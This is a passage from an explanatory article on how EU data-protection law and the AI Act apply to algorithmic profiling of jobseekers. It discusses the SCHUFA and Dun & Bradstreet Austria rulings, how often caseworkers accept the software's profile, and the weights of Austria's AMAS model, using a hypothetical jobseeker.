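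The amendment also changed some duties. Agencies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. For the assessment under Article 27, they can reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment and fill in a standard questionnaire. That saves work, but a questionnaire could easily miss the fear of sanctions that might keep Marta quiet. A more promising change widens permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health. The 2024 act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if other data wasn't sufficient and they met strict conditions. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to other AI systems. An employment agency could therefore check a tool it had bought for discrimination that an individual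 explanation can hide.

### When a caseworker's approval isn't really a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, for example when a law authorises such decisions and protects the person's interests. Cutting Marta's benefit would clearly have a significant enough effect, and refusing her a training place might, but suggesting an optional vacancy probably wouldn't.

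An agency can try to avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker approve each result. The EU Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

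Employment services divide the work in the same way, except that the software and the official usually belong to one agency. Scott and colleagues report that Polish staff accepted the automatic profile in 99.4% of cases. Participants in another of their workshops said that the system recorded every override, so some counsellors feared that managers were using it to check on them. These accounts strongly suggest that officials were mostly signing off decisions made by the software.

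As in Sweden, though, a high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that caseworkers draw strongly on the software. Suppose 1,000 jobseekers get a profile, and caseworkers accept 994. If the caseworkers would have reached the same result on their own in 990 cases, the software changed at most a handful of decisions. If they would have agreed in only 800, they accepted the profile against their own judgement in 194 of the other 200. The acceptance rate is 99.4% in both scenarios, but caseworkers draw strongly on the software only in the second. An agency could measure the difference by having caseworkers record their own judgement in a sample of cases before they see the profile.

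The court didn't set a percentage in SCHUFA, so working conditions will probably matter too. A caseworker who sees only a category, has ten minutes for the meeting and must justify every departure from the tool's recommendation has little freedom to decide. Swedish caseworkers' freedom is also limited because they must ask a special group before overturning a refusal, although they departed from the tool's recommendations in 13.5% of cases in 2022.

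If the decision counts as automated, the jobseeker can demand a much better explanation. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

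For Marta, that could mean learning that the agency had no driving licence on record for her and that having one would have moved her into the group that gets a course. But she has this right only if the decision counts as automated. If caseworkers play a real part in the decision, the agency owes her less under these rules, although she may be just as puzzled by the result. Article 86 of the AI Act will narrow that gap because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output.

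### The Austrian case

AMAS, a model the Austrian employment service planned to use nationwide from 2021, combined these problems. It sorted people into three groups using two different forecasts. People went into the top group if their chance of three months' work within the next seven months was above 66%, and into the bottom group if their chance of six months' work within two years was below 25%. Everyone else went into the middle group, which was meant to get the most support.

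The agency published a version of the model's weights. Bauer and colleagues list −0.14 for being a woman, −0.15 for care responsibilities, −0.67 for a health problem and −0.7 for being over 50. They describe these as reductions in the probability of finding work, but that can't be right, because a person with a 50% chance would fall below zero at 50. The weights come from a logistic regression, which adds them up on a different scale:

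ln(p / (1 − p)) = sum of the weights

*p* is the chance of finding work. Suppose everything else in Marta's record would give her a 70% chance on the shorter forecast. Her sex, age and bad back together subtract 1.51 from the log-odds, which lowers her chance to 34%. She drops out of the top group, and the longer forecast determines whether she gets the middle group's support or is placed in the bottom group.

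Critics objected that the model turned existing disadvantages into a reason to give people less help. The published version counted care responsibilities only against women. Researchers cited by Scott and colleagues also pointed out that broad categories grouped people with very different lives, and that data from past years couldn't reflect a shock such as the pandemic. Counsellors would see a single score with very little explanation, sometimes in a ten-minute meeting, and jobseekers would have no right to question or appeal their group. The Dutch tool, by contrast, gave counsellors a score for each risk factor and determined only who needed an in-person appointment.

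The Austrian agency replied that the weights reflected inequality in the labour market and did not create it. It wanted to make counselling more efficient, spend money where it would help most and reduce arbitrary differences between counsellors. It also insisted that the score was only a second opinion and that counsellors could change a jobseeker's group.

The first part of that defence is reasonable. If employers hire fewer women over 50, a model that ignored this would overestimate Marta's chances of finding work. But a low chance of finding work doesn't show that a course wouldn't help her, and the weights contain no evidence about whether it would.

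Austrian courts considered whether the system gave counsellors only a second opinion. The data protection authority blocked the system in 2020, but the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December of that year, largely because counsellors would have the final say. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that decision. It held that counsellors' formal power to decide was not enough to rule out an automated decision. The lower court had to examine how strongly the calculated chances would influence what counsellors did.

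That is difficult to establish for a system that never went into full use, because there is no long record of routine decisions to examine. A court can look at the instructions, the training and the time allowed for each meeting. It would learn more from a trial in which counsellors received some deliberately wrong scores for fictional jobseekers. If they followed a wrong score and put a healthy 30-year-old with a steady work record into the bottom group, the agency could hardly call the score a second opinion.
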